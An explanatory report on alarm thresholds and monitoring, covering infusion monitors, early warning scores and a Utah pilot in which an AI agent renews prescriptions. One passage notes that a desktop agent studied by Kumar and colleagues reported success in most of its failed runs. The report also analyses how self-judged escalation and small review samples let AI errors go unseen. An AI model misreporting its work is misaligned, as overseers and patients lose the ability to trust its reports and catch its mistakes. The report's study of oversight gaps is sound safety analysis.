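The FDA recommends that artificial pancreas systems adequately reduce the risks from wrong sensor readings and wrong doses, and suggests that developers simulate such errors, as Zhou and colleagues note. Its broader 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. In that guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to plan fallback modes and to consider whether users will lose track of what the device is doing or rely on it too much. These are recommendations, and a manufacturer may satisfy the agency in another way.

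The international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarms by how bad the harm could be and how soon it could come.

| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High priority | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm signal |

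"Immediate" means that a person usually won't have time to fix the problem by hand, and "prompt" means that they usually will. An alarm in the first column is therefore not enough protection by itself, and the device needs a fallback action. The standard also requires signals that let people tell the priorities apart, such as a flashing red light for high and a flashing yellow one for medium. It sets no maximum false-alarm rate, so a device can comply and still give frequent false alarms.

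### A drip monitor on two wards

Evidence from real patients is easier to find for simpler machines. In *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system*, Tong, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied a device that counts the drops in an intravenous drip, adjusts the flow, and alerts a nurse by wristwatch when something is wrong. It can also clamp the tube by itself. A Chinese hospital installed 99 of the devices in a neurology ward and an orthopaedic ward in September 2022.

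The paper gives alarm limits of 15% above or below the set rate for routine drugs, 10% for high-risk drugs, and 5% for volumes of 50 millilitres or less. It is unclear whether the two tighter limits ever triggered alarms, because another passage describes a single limit of 15%, and in the discussion the researchers recommend extending the tighter limits to alarms, which suggests they had not yet done so. They did use all three limits to judge whether a drip had finished on time.

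In the first year the devices raised 114,793 alerts, or about 315 a day.

| Type of alert | Number | Average time until a nurse resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, too slow or too fast | 85,322 | 2.12 minutes |
| Drip finished | 25,060 | 2.51 minutes |
| Air in the tube | 4,411 | 1.81 minutes |

The paper mistakenly reports 205.6 alerts per 1,000 infusions; its own figures give about 2,056. Even the corrected figure is not a true rate, because it divides alerts from all infusions on the wards by the number of infusions of only 16 common drugs.

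After the devices arrived, the share of drips that finished on time rose from 36% to 47%. But many records from the year before were incomplete, and if all the drips with missing records had finished on time, the share would have fallen slightly. Complications such as inflamed veins fell from 18 to 6 among roughly 3,850 patients in each year. A month-by-month analysis found no significant change in complications when the devices arrived or in the trend afterwards, so the devices may have helped, but the study can't establish that they did.

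Nobody measured how many of the alerts were false. Tong and colleagues describe an audit in which two nurses would judge the alerts independently, and the hospital would adjust the limits if more than 30% of one type of alert were false for two months in a row. They report no results from the audit.

Their remedies for alarm fatigue are also only proposals. They suggest raising an alert only after a disturbance has lasted 5 to 8 seconds, and just logging shorter ones, such as those caused by a patient moving an arm. They would also ignore peaks in the drip rate shorter than 2 seconds. The added delay looks small, since 8 seconds is about 6% of the 2.12 minutes that nurses took to resolve a flow alert. Air in the tube may need an exception, or at least a clamp that closes immediately.

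The averaging window also limits how small a change a device can measure. At 60 drops a minute, 8 drops fall in 8 seconds, so one drop more or fewer changes the count by 12.5%. A device that averaged over 8 seconds would therefore measure a change beyond the 5% and 10% limits whenever a single drop came early. To measure a 5% change, it would have to count at least 20 drops, which takes 20 seconds. A builder who tightens the limit without lengthening the measurement mostly gets more false alarms.

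### How often to calculate the score

*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) shows how large this effect can be in surgical patients. Its question applies to any anomaly score, including one for an AI agent. Nurses normally calculate an early warning score a few times a day by giving points for abnormal heart rate, breathing, temperature and other vital signs. In this study, wireless sensors recorded these signs every minute, and the researchers calculated afterwards what alarms the scores would have produced. They compared 14 patients who had complications with 32 who did not.

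| Method | Complications flagged within the 24 hours before treatment | Alarms per patient per day | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' own measurements | 40% at most | 0.6 at most | 80% |
| Hourly sensor score, threshold 3 | 80% | 2 | 85% |
| Hourly sensor score, threshold 5 | 67% | 1.2 | 83% |
| Separate limit for each vital sign, hourly | 87% | 2 | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 removed 40% of the alarms. Calculating the score every minute instead of every hour produced up to 70 alarms per patient per day. On a ward with 30 patients, that would be 2,100 alarms a day, compared with 36 to 60 with hourly scores.

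The reason is that a score near the threshold keeps crossing it. In this system, a rate of 20 breaths a minute adds one point and a rate of 21 adds two. If a patient's other signs add one point, a breathing rate that wavers between 20 and 21 moves the total between 2 and 3, and each rise sets off a new alarm. An hourly average crosses the threshold far less often, but it is slower to show a sudden collapse because it includes up to an hour of earlier, normal readings.

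An alarm threshold is tied to the time window it was chosen for. If an insulin monitor works well with a score every five minutes, it will need a new threshold when a new sensor reports every minute, even if the patient, the controller and the scoring rules stay the same. An alarm may also go off repeatedly as the score moves back and forth across the threshold. A builder can reduce this without averaging scores over a long period by using two thresholds, so that the alarm goes off at 3 but can't go off again until the score has fallen to 1.

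### Agents that deal with patients

Monitoring a language-model agent that talks to patients is a different problem, because much of the evidence of how well it is doing comes from what patients choose to tell it. The agent has no equivalent of a glucose sensor, which sends a reading every five minutes regardless of what the user says.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI agent renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the announced rules, the agent may renew only drugs that the patient already takes, excluding controlled drugs, and it passes a case to a doctor when it is uncertain. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the agent can handle that class without a review of every case.

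A program can enforce the limit on drugs, like any written rule. Requiring the agent to hand over when uncertain is weaker protection, because it relies on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent reported success in most of its failed runs, and a prescribing agent could likewise be confidently wrong about a patient who forgot to mention a new medicine. A firmer rule would require a handover based on facts that a program can check, such as a missing blood test, a recent hospital stay or a second drug that interacts with the first.

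The review of 250 cases is useful but can't reliably detect rare errors. If the agent wrongly renewed 1 prescription in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that the 250 cases contained no errors. If the doctors found none, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in 10,000.

A count of escalated cases would leave the same gap, because the misses are among the cases the agent did not escalate. A random sample of those cases has to be large to find any misses. If 1 renewal in 1,000 is wrong, a review of 500 has only a 39% chance of including a wrong one. Reviewers could find more misses by adding cases with known risk factors, such as poor kidney function or a long list of medicines, and by checking whether patients went to hospital in the weeks after a renewal.

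The same applies to an agent that phones patients after surgery and can hand calls to a nurse. A patient who says "chest pain" will trigger almost any handover rule, but one who says they are "a bit tired" and have stopped climbing the stairs may not. In that case, nurses who listen only to the calls the agent passes on will never hear the second patient.
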